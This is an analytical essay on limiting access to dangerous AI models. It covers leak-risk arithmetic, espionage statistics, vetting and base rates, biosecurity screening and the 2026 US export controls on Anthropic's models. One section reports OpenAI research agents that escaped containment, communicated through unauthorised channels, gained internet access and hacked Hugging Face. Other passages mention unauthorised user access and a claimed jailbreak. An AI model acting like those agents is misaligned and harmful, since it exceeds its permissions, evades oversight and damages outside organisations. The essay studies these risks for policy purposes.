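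The weakest part of the resilience argument is that it depends on somebody improving defences. Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments have done too little and that the US federal government is not known for doing this kind of work well. If a developer releases a dangerous model and nobody strengthens hospitals' defences, the public is exposed to the danger without the resilience that was supposed to limit it. The argument gives governments a strong reason to improve defences, but it justifies dropping restrictions only where they keep defenders out or make everyone else complacent.

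Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their approach would be risky if AI became a superintelligence that people could not control, because open releases would make it harder to contain. They recommend promoting openness cautiously and being ready to change course. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their policies may be right for the opposite reason: AI's unusual power makes it especially important not to slow down defenders while adversaries speed up. But the reply also favors keeping the technology's direction under Western control, which open weights would make harder.

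### Where this view and the small-group view part

Both sides agree that some capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, that insiders can misuse them, and that nobody can recall leaked weights. Most critics would also accept some temporary restriction. The exception is Howard, who wants the most powerful models to be open.

Supporters and critics of limiting access to a small group disagree about whether people without a capability can be safe while a few others have it. Supporters think they can, if the insiders fix the flaws that threaten everyone else and inspectors keep the insiders honest. Critics think people are safe only if they have the capability too, or if someone independent who will act for them does.

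## Does the danger grow with the number of people?

Every person added to a group might object to misuse, but might also leak. The formula for the chance of an objection therefore gives the chance of a leak too. If each of n people has a probability p of causing a leak in a given year, and they act independently:

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The probability that a given person doesn't leak during the year is 1 − p. The probability that none of n people leaks is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

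Suppose p is 0.05 per cent, so that one person in 2,000 leaks each year. That figure is invented, but the group sizes in the table are realistic. The first two are Anthropic's limits on approved users per organisation in its two highest tiers, and the third is the rough estimate given earlier for all of Project Glasswing.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.2% |
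| 75 | 3.7% |
| 5,000 | 92% |

To make 5,000 people as safe as 75, vetting would have to cut each person's chance of leaking about 67-fold, from one in 2,000 to about one in 133,000. A tenfold cut would still leave a 22 per cent chance that at least one of the 5,000 leaks. Moderate cuts in headcount also achieve little at this value of p. Halving the group lowers the chance of a leak only to 71 per cent.

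The chance of a leak also depends on how long the capability must stay restricted. If defenders need only the five-month head start estimated earlier, the chance of a leak in that time is about 1.6 per cent for 75 people and 65 per cent for 5,000.

### One leak or many

The chance of at least one leak is the right measure of risk for model weights, because a single stolen copy is enough and nobody can recall it. It is less useful for gated access, because the developer can close an account. If a user lends a friend their login, the damage is limited to what the friend does before the account is closed.

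For gated access, the expected number of leaks, n × p, is a better guide. With 5,000 users and the invented p, it is 2.5 a year. That might be acceptable if each leak does little harm and the other users fix thousands of flaws, but not if a single leak could cause a disaster. So the same number of people can be reasonable if they only send requests to a monitored model, but far too high if they can copy the weights.

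### How often cleared Americans spy

A more realistic value of p could start with people the US government has trusted with secrets. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Defense Department, has collected public information about American spies for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses PERSEREC's database to study 209 people who committed espionage or closely related offences. Many held no security clearance when they began.

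| Period in which they began | Offenders | Known to hold a clearance when they began | Cleared offenders per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 1.5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 1.4 |

If p, the chance that one person leaks in a given year, were 0.05 per cent, a million clearance holders would produce 500 leakers a year. The database records only five a year, even in its worst decade.

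To turn these counts into a rate, we need the number of people who held clearances. We assume it was between one million and five million at any time. The rate is highest using the 1980s count with one million holders, and lowest using the count since 1990 with five million.

| Yearly chance per person | 25 people | 75 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 per million (the invented p) | 1.2% | 3.7% | 92% |
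| 5 per million (highest rate) | 0.01% | 0.04% | 2.5% |
| 0.28 per million (lowest rate) | 0.0007% | 0.002% | 0.14% |

When p is this small, the chance of a leak is almost exactly n × p. A group of 5,000 is still about 67 times as risky as a group of 75, but both risks are low. Quoting only the ratio can make the larger group sound reckless, even if it would probably go decades without a leak. The case for a very small group therefore also needs evidence that p is high.

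A later PERSEREC study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), had similar results. It found 83 people who had removed classified or unclassified Defense Department material without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017, an average of about 2.6 people a year. All but one were current or former employees, service members or contractors. The two studies probably share many cases, so the later one only weakly confirms the earlier one.

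### Why the true rate could be higher

Both studies rely on public sources, and some spies stay hidden for decades. In 1983 Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, who became a lawyer for several US government agencies. The US government did not make her indictment public until 2013. Herbig says other cases undoubtedly remain undiscovered. If only one cleared spy in ten ever enters the database, the range for 5,000 people rises to between 1.4 and 22 per cent.

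Cleared Americans also differ from people who work with AI models. They have passed a government investigation, and they risk many years in prison if they spy. An engineer at a partner firm may have passed only an ordinary employment check. But the clearance figures include people whose secrets are worth little to foreign governments, and a spy service has much more reason to approach someone who can copy a leading model's weights.

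Espionage is also only one way a capability can leak. The databases were not designed to count someone who lets a curious friend try a restricted model, or who leaves a password where others can find it. For the invented p to be correct, AI users would have to leak between 100 and 1,800 times as often as people with clearances are known to have spied. That seems much too high for espionage, but not obviously too high for carelessness and favours to friends.

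Based on the data, p could lie anywhere in a range that spans more than a factor of 1,000. The chance that a vetted person deliberately sells secrets is probably near the bottom of that range, while the chance that someone casually shares access could be near the top. Large groups look much more dangerous when the risk is casual sharing, but each of those leaks usually does less harm.

### People who aren't average or independent

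The formula uses the same p for everyone, but real groups contain a few people who are much more likely to leak than the rest. Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 each have a 5 per cent chance of leaking and the other 4,950 have none. The chance of at least one leak is still about 92 per cent. If vetting could identify and exclude those 50, the remaining 4,950 would pose no risk of a leak. A group of 75 chosen from the original 5,000 without vetting would be more dangerous, because it would have a slightly better than even chance of including at least one of the 50.

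A large group can be safer than a small one if the people who choose its members are much better at spotting risky applicants. Nobody can spot them perfectly, and the comparison only shows how good vetting would have to be to offset the added risk of a larger group.

The formula also assumes that one person's decision to leak doesn't affect anyone else's. Velazquez met Ana Montes at graduate school in 1984, befriended her and recruited her for Cuban intelligence. Montes later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. When leakers recruit each other, the same number of them produces fewer separate leaks. If leakers always came in pairs, the 5,000 people with the invented p would have a 71 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year instead of 92 per cent. This is only slightly reassuring, because two people who work together can take more, cover for each other and defeat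 a rule that requires two people to approve anything sensitive.

### A spy service needs one recruit

The formula is least suitable for a determined spy service, which doesn't wait for a random member of the group to become disloyal. It chooses whom to approach, and it can stop when one person agrees. If it approaches k people and each agrees with probability q:

chance of a recruit = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

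The size of the group doesn't appear in this formula. If the service can make ten approaches and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, it has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one recruit, whether the group has 75 members or 5,000. Headcount affects the result only indirectly. A larger group gives the service more people to choose from, so it may find some with debts or grievances, which raises q. In a smaller group, security staff can pay more attention to each member, so an approach is more likely to be discovered.

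RAND's experts thought the most capable states would have a better than 80 per cent chance of winning an employee's cooperation. This suggests that cutting a group from 5,000 people to 75 would not be enough protection against those states. The 75 would also need close supervision and technical limits on what any one person can take.

However, 60 per cent of known spies who began after 1990 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter, and family or friends recruited the rest. The ordinary headcount formula fits the volunteers better, although they may also be easier to catch than people trained by professionals.

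### People nobody counted

An access list can name 25 people when many more can reach the capability. Of Herbig's 209 offenders, 62 had no clearance when they began, and 21 of those 62 relied on an accomplice who had access. One of the 21 was Gwendolyn Myers, who worked at a bookshop and a bank in Washington. Her husband, Kendall, brought home notes and documents from his job at the State Department, and she typed them up for Cuba.

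Another ten relied on memories of classified information they had seen earlier. For a capability that people can remember, such as an unreported software flaw, n should therefore include everyone who has ever had access. A small group with high turnover can end up with many former members.

Contractors are also easy to leave out. Their share of the offenders roughly doubled, from 11 per cent of those who began spying in the 1980s to 21 per cent of those who began after 1990. Herbig thinks this probably reflects the government's greater use of contractors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the increase doesn't prove that a contractor is more likely to spy than an employee.

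*Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that they got in partly because one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cybersecurity work, and the reports don't suggest that they obtained its weights.

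Bloomberg based its story on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He may be right about the long run, but this leak isn't good evidence for his argument. With 5,000 users and the invented p, the chance of a leak on any one day is only about 0.7 per cent, and this one reportedly happened on the first day. It also came through one of Anthropic's vendors and, as far as anyone has reported, not through an employee of Apple or Microsoft,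 so Anthropic could have had the same leak with only five partner companies.

Lindner also concluded that if members of a random online forum could get in, China already had. That is possible, but the reports contain no evidence for it. They better support counting everyone who can reach the systems where the model runs, including contractors, and securing those systems first.

Stolen credentials add people with access in the same way, because a developer that sees a valid API key may not know the wrong person is using it.

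### Two engineers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google used to train large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he later founded a company in China that proposed to build similar systems. Prosecutors said that while he was promoting the company in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be at the office.

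In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government. The judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports.

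A limit on the number of people who may use a dangerous model would not have stopped Ding, because he took information about how to build the machines used to train models. Many engineers need some of that information to do their jobs. His case supports the basic worry behind the headcount formula, since one employee with ordinary access took a great deal over about a year. But better monitoring might have caught him much sooner without reducing the number of engineers.

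The other case is at OpenAI, and no court has decided it yet. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, in October. OpenAI had found a recording device behind a television in a conference room that its executives used. According to the criminal complaint, cameras showed him almost a dozen times in September near the room, which he had no authority to enter. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027.

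If the allegations are true, Alfozan only had to work in the same building as the executives, not be on the list of people allowed to hear their discussions. A company that limits a secret to 25 people but lets hundreds of others walk past the room where they discuss it has not reduced n to 25.

Herbig's database covers only American citizens, so neither engineer would appear in it even if both had been convicted of spying before 2015. Ding is a Chinese national and Alfozan is a Saudi national. Their cases show that the database leaves out part of the workforce at AI companies, but two cases are too few to show whether foreign employees are more or less likely to leak than Americans.

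### Harm without a leaker

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone having leaked them. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research model that it kept for internal use and was testing, along with several others, with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and got into other organisations' systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unapproved shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report. The three investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked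 Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. But OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings before the attack.

A model that no outsider may use is already under a very strict access rule, and the rule didn't protect Hugging Face. The headcount formula leaves out this kind of harm. If r is the yearly chance that the model itself causes serious harm during authorised work, and the two risks are independent:

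chance of a leak or harm by the model = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − r)

Suppose r is 5 per cent, another invented figure, and p is 0.05 per cent. Cutting the group from 75 people to 25 lowers the total from 8.5 per cent to 6.2 per cent. Further cuts cannot bring the total below 5 per cent while the company keeps running the model. To reduce r, the company has to contain its agents better, train them to behave better or run them less often.

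The number of users may still affect r, but a smaller group could either raise or lower it. Fewer users might start fewer risky tests, although 25 people can run thousands of agents. A smaller group also has fewer people to read the logs and notice that the agents are talking to each other.

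## Can vetting tell safe people from unsafe ones?

In the earlier example, vetting would have to cut each person's chance of leaking by a factor of 67 to make 5,000 users as safe as 75. If all the risk comes from a few people, vetting would have to find and exclude about 98.5 per cent of those people. Vetters have to rely on documents, records and references, most of which were created for other purposes.

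### What a check can establish

A developer that vets an applicant might want to know five things:

- **Identity:** is she who she claims to be?
- **Competence:** can she do the work?
- **Affiliation:** who employs her or vouches for her?
- **Past conduct:** what has she done before?
- **Intent:** what will she do with the access?

The developer cares most about intent, and no document records it. The table shows what five common credentials reveal.

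| Credential | Identity | Competence | Affiliation | Past conduct | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | Weakly | Yes, in the subject studied | Only a past one | No | No |
| Employer | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only if the employer checked | No |
| Professional certificate | Weakly | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| Security clearance | Yes | No | Yes, through a sponsor | Yes | Indirectly |
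| Passport | Yes | No | Nationality only | No | No |

A professional certificate can be strong evidence of competence. To earn the OSCP, a well-known qualification for penetration testers, a candidate has just under 24 hours to break into a set of practice machines. Someone who can do that can also break into a hospital's network. Testing for competence keeps out people who would waste the access or cause an accident, but not skilled criminals. If a model mainly helps people who already have some skill, the test may even favour the applicants who could do the most harm with it.

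A security clearance comes closest to testing intent. Investigators look into an applicant's debts, drug use, criminal record and foreign contacts, and they talk to people who know her. They want to learn whether somebody could bribe or pressure her, and whether she has lied about her past. The result is still a guess about how she will behave, and her circumstances may change after she passes.

Identity checks can deter misuse without predicting who will attempt it, because a user has more to lose if she knows the developer can trace her account to her real name. This works on people who fear arrest, but it does much less against a spy service that can forge documents or a criminal in a country that won't prosecute him.

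### The EU's vetted researchers

European law has a definition of a "vetted researcher", though for a different kind of access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, lets researchers obtain internal data from platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator grants the status to researchers who show that they meet seven conditions:

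1. They belong to a research organisation, such as a university or a non-profit institute.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They disclose who funds the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential, and they explain how.
5. They need the data they ask for, for the length of time they ask for it.
6. They will use it to study risks to society from the service, such as the spread of illegal content, or how well the company reduces those risks.
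7. They commit to publishing their results free of charge.

Conditions 1 to 3 concern affiliation and money, and condition 4 tests one kind of competence. The last two require a purpose and a promise, the closest the definition comes to addressing intent. None of the conditions requires a criminal-record check. The regulator relies mostly on the institution behind the applicant and on the plan for protecting the data.

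Two features would transfer well to dangerous AI models. First, approval works on a need-to-know basis. It covers only the research described in the application, so a researcher approved for one project can't use it to get data for another. Second, the requirements are looser for less sensitive data. For data that is already public, Article 40 does not require researchers to belong to a research organisation.

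The conditions on affiliation and commercial independence would work badly for access to dangerous AI capabilities. They would exclude an independent researcher who has published 30 security flaws, a junior tester at an accredited firm, and every Microsoft engineer who wants to fix Windows. A commercial interest is a reason for suspicion when someone studies a platform from outside, but it comes with the job for someone who has to repair a product.

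### Two bad actors among 5,000 applicants

Suppose 5,000 people apply for access and two of them intend to misuse it. The developer has a check that catches 80 per cent of bad actors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people. On average:

- Bad actors flagged: 80% of 2 = 1.6
- Honest people flagged: 5% of 4,998 = 250

The check flags about 250 people, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are bad actors. In general, if b is the share of applicants who are bad actors, s the share of bad actors the check catches and f the share of honest people it wrongly flags:

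share of flagged people who are bad actors = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With b at 0.04 per cent, s at 80 per cent and f at 5 per cent, this comes to 0.6 per cent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When what a test looks for is very rare, even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms. For half of the flagged people to be bad actors, the check could wrongly flag only about one honest person in 3,100.

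A developer could reject everyone the check flags. It would lose 5 per cent of its honest applicants, and the rate of bad actors among those it admits would fall from one in 2,500 to about one in 12,000. That nearly fivefold reduction is useful, but much smaller than a 67-fold one. There would still be a 36 per cent chance that at least one of the two bad actors had got through.

It could instead give the flagged people a second check. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 14 people fail both, and roughly one in eleven of them is a bad actor. Far fewer honest people lose access this way. But the two checks together miss 36 per cent of bad actors, compared with 20 per cent for the first check alone, because a bad actor now needs to pass only one of them.

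The figure of two in 5,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Bad actors among 5,000 applicants | Bad actors flagged | Honest people flagged | Bad actors as a share of those flagged | Bad actors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 250 | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 50 | 40 | 248 | 14% | 10 |
| 500 | 400 | 225 | 64% | 100 |

The top row is closer to a company that screens its own engineers. It may even overstate how many of them are dangerous, since the highest rate of known spying by cleared Americans was about five per million a year. The lower rows may describe a web page where anyone can ask for a powerful hacking tool, since criminals have a reason to apply. In an open programme, a flagged applicant is therefore much more likely to be a bad actor, but many more bad actors also get through. A check that is almost useless for choosing employees could still be well worth running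 on strangers, as long as something else limits what the people it misses can do.

A developer can also respond to a flag with something milder than rejection. It might ask for another document, keep the more dangerous functions switched off or read the person's logs more carefully. These measures matter most where applicants cannot appeal, as with OpenAI's verification in August, because most of the people flagged in the top row have done nothing wrong.

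### Checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens

The United States has screened biologists on a large scale for more than 20 years. Its select agent programme covers pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory has to register with the programme and name each person who has a legitimate need for access. The FBI then does a security risk assessment of each person, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* describes as an electronic records check.

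The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) describes the steps of the assessment. The applicant sends a form and fingerprints. Analysts search criminal, immigration, military, mental-health and terrorism records, including classified FBI databases. They decide whether the applicant meets the legal definition of a "restricted person", and the health or agriculture department then grants or denies access.

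Most grounds for restriction are matters of record, such as a conviction or indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, a past commitment to a mental institution or unlawful drug use. A biologist who has used marijuana in the past year can lose access even if the drug is legal in her state. Only a few grounds relate closely to intent, such as a federal agency's reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in terrorism or works for a foreign power.

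The Federal Select Agent Program reports 8,902 active assessments at 230 registered organisations in 2024, and 18 people denied access that year. The FBI reported a higher figure of 10,736 people being monitored in July 2024. By then it had completed 88,536 assessments since the programme began and restricted 500 people, equal to about 0.6 per cent of assessments. The assessments cover a smaller number of individuals, because people have to renew their approval.

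These figures show that a government can check a group larger than Project Glasswing's probably is while turning away very few applicants. They don't measure how well the check finds dangerous people. Laboratories reported no thefts in 2024, but that could be because the FBI had excluded would-be thieves, the rules had deterred them, or hardly anyone wanted to steal a pathogen. The 500 people were restricted because they met a legal criterion, and most may never have intended any harm.

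The FBI also monitors people after approving them. It gets an automatic notice if one of them is arrested, and it enrols all foreign-born applicants in a similar service run by the Department of Homeland Security. Approvals once lasted five years and now last at most three. A developer that checks a user's ID only at sign-up has no comparable monitoring.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters, acting alone. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

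The FBI's genetic evidence linked the spores in the letters to a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found the evidence consistent with that link. But it concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not review the rest of the investigation or give an opinion on whether Ivins was guilty.

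If the FBI was right about Ivins, almost none of the credentials in the table would have identified him as a threat. He used his real identity, held a doctorate and a security clearance, and worked for the army. He had worked on anthrax for two decades and helped to develop vaccines against it. He had not passed an FBI assessment, because the FBI began assessing laboratory staff only after the 2001 attacks.

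Better vetting might have excluded Ivins. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed his medical records and found a history that should have disqualified him from a clearance, if the army had looked for it. The danger is easier to see in hindsight. Many people have had serious mental illness and never hurt anyone, so a rule strict enough to exclude him would also have excluded honest scientists, and might have discouraged others from seeking treatment.

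The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had passed screening. The report therefore covers how to monitor employees at work as well as how to decide whom to admit.

The US government also asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether to add a national reliability programme for these laboratories. Such programmes, which the military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons, can include psychological assessments, medical reviews and drug tests. The board advised against it in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). It found too little evidence that the extra measures would stop an insider, and concluded that they did not justify the burden on laboratories. It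 preferred to improve the existing checks and encourage a culture in which scientists take responsibility for security and report worrying behaviour.

At a meeting a month before the final report, NSABB had said that a very burdensome programme could discourage responsible scientists from the work, while a very weak one could leave the country vulnerable to people who wanted to misuse the pathogens. The board concluded that evidence was missing, which doesn't prove that psychological screening fails. The government still added some vetting. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards.

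### Klaus Fuchs

The most damaging known spy among cleared scientists was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined Britain's secret atomic bomb research in 1941 and became a British subject a year later. He then went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed the bomb. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. After the war he ran the theoretical physics division at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre.

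Vetting did not expose Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy in more than eight years of atomic research. British security officers considered his case several times and let him continue, and the Americans relied on British assurances about him. He confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had deciphered Soviet messages that pointed to him.

In the 1930s the German consul in Bristol had warned the British authorities that Fuchs was a communist. But the consul served the Nazi government, which had good reason to denounce refugees, and many communists who fled Germany never spied. The security officers therefore faced the base-rate problem. Excluding everyone with a similar report on file would have stopped Fuchs, but the project would also have lost some honest physicists it badly needed.

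A ban on foreigners would not have stopped the leaks either. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, were born in New York.

### The nationality test of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that made nationality the test for access to its two newest models, the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Both had launched three days earlier. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need an "individually-validated license" to export either model to any country or release it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.

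The letter applied to people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is legally treated as having exported it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A British engineer with a green card could therefore keep working on Mythos 5 in San Francisco, but a British colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

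Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night because it had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that users don't have to state their nationality when they sign up for such a service, and can disguise their location with a cheap commercial tool. Even the photo ID that OpenAI asks its verified defenders for would not have been enough, because a driver's licence doesn't usually show citizenship. Anthropic would have had to collect passports or immigration papers from a very large number of people.

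Its business customers would have had the same difficulty. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model through an internal tool or an automated agent that sends requests to it. A company would have to know which of its programs used the model and the nationality of everyone who used those programs.

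#### The government's reasons

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his argument. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that he thought could make a cyber weapon usable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, the company refused, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon.

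Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic disputed the facts, saying the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said that in the demonstration it saw, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. It argued that no developer could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to have it recalled.

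The government's account explains why it wanted Fable 5 offline much better than why it chose nationality as the test. If the safeguards had failed, an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Officials may have chosen the test because export law was the quickest tool they had, not because they had concluded foreign users were the main danger.

A better argument for considering nationality is that a foreign intelligence service can threaten an engineer's family at home, or rely on a law that obliges citizens to help it, and American vetting can't easily detect either. But this supports caution about particular countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order nonetheless covered the citizens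 of every country, including close allies. The select agent programme uses nationality much more narrowly. It excludes citizens of states that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

Excluding every foreign person is a blunt rule. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 1,500 of them foreign persons in the legal sense, and both of its bad actors are among the 1,500, which is the assumption most favourable to the rule. The rule stops both bad actors but also excludes 1,498 honest people, about six times as many as the imperfect check did in the earlier example. If one of the two bad actors is American, the rule misses that person.

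#### The security experts' objections

Alex Stamos organised an open letter against the order. SecurityWeek reported that more than 100 security experts and leaders had signed it by 14 June, including people from Adobe and Nvidia. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150. The signatories wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them regularly used other models for the same work. They asked the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. Stamos feared the order would set a precedent that American models could not do defensive security research.

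Many of the signatories use such models in their work, so they had an interest in the outcome. The measurements only partly support their claim that Mythos was not unique. AISI had found other models close behind the earlier Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI thought the Preview was clearly ahead at exploiting flaws. Even if Mythos was unique, the order would have been a poor filter because, as R Street notes, it did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer to someone abroad.

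Rozenshtein also warned that the ban on Anthropic's own staff could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the weakness that worried the government. He thought that over time such bans would make it very difficult for American developers to keep the foreign specialists they depend on.

#### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis for the order was doubtful too. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Copying model weights probably involves one, but an ordinary user never sees the weights, the source code or the design. The Harvard Law Review essay compares ordinary use with cloud computing, which the export bureau has treated as a service outside its rules.

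The government could answer that access sometimes does reveal the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay replies that engineers can also work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, though with great effort, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version.

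Rozenshtein thought the legal case more plausible, at least for particular answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. But he also noted that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which was why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

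#### From passports to employers

On 26 June Lutnick changed the criterion for access to Mythos 5. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 and on all other organisations stayed in place. Lutnick wrote that he had found the safeguards against diversion appropriate, and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

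So a foreign engineer whom the government had considered too risky to use Mythos 5 on 25 June could use it once her employer was on the list, although nothing about her had changed. Affiliation at least lets the government hold an employer responsible. But like every credential in the table except the clearance, it involves no investigation of the individual.

Four days later the government withdrew the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the commitments Anthropic had made in return: to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for these and future releases, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments concerned users' nationality.

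## What restricted access costs research and defence

The controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, too short to show how restrictions affect research. Biology has a much longer record of restricted access, and a team at Carnegie Mellon University measured how the rules on select agents, the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, changed American research.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

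The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people, such as convicted felons, from possessing select agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 required laboratories to register and their staff to undergo FBI checks.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after the laws. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia but isn't on the select agent list, because anything that affected microbiology in general should have affected research on it too. They excluded publications that don't require work with a pathogen, such as review articles, and divided the number of papers by US research funding. The table shows the averages reported in CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010)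 and the cost per paper they imply.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

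The team concluded that select agent research had become perhaps two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, and the laws can't explain that. If select agent research would have followed the same trend without the laws, the extra increase is smaller:

- Anthrax: (17 ÷ 3) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) = 3.7 times
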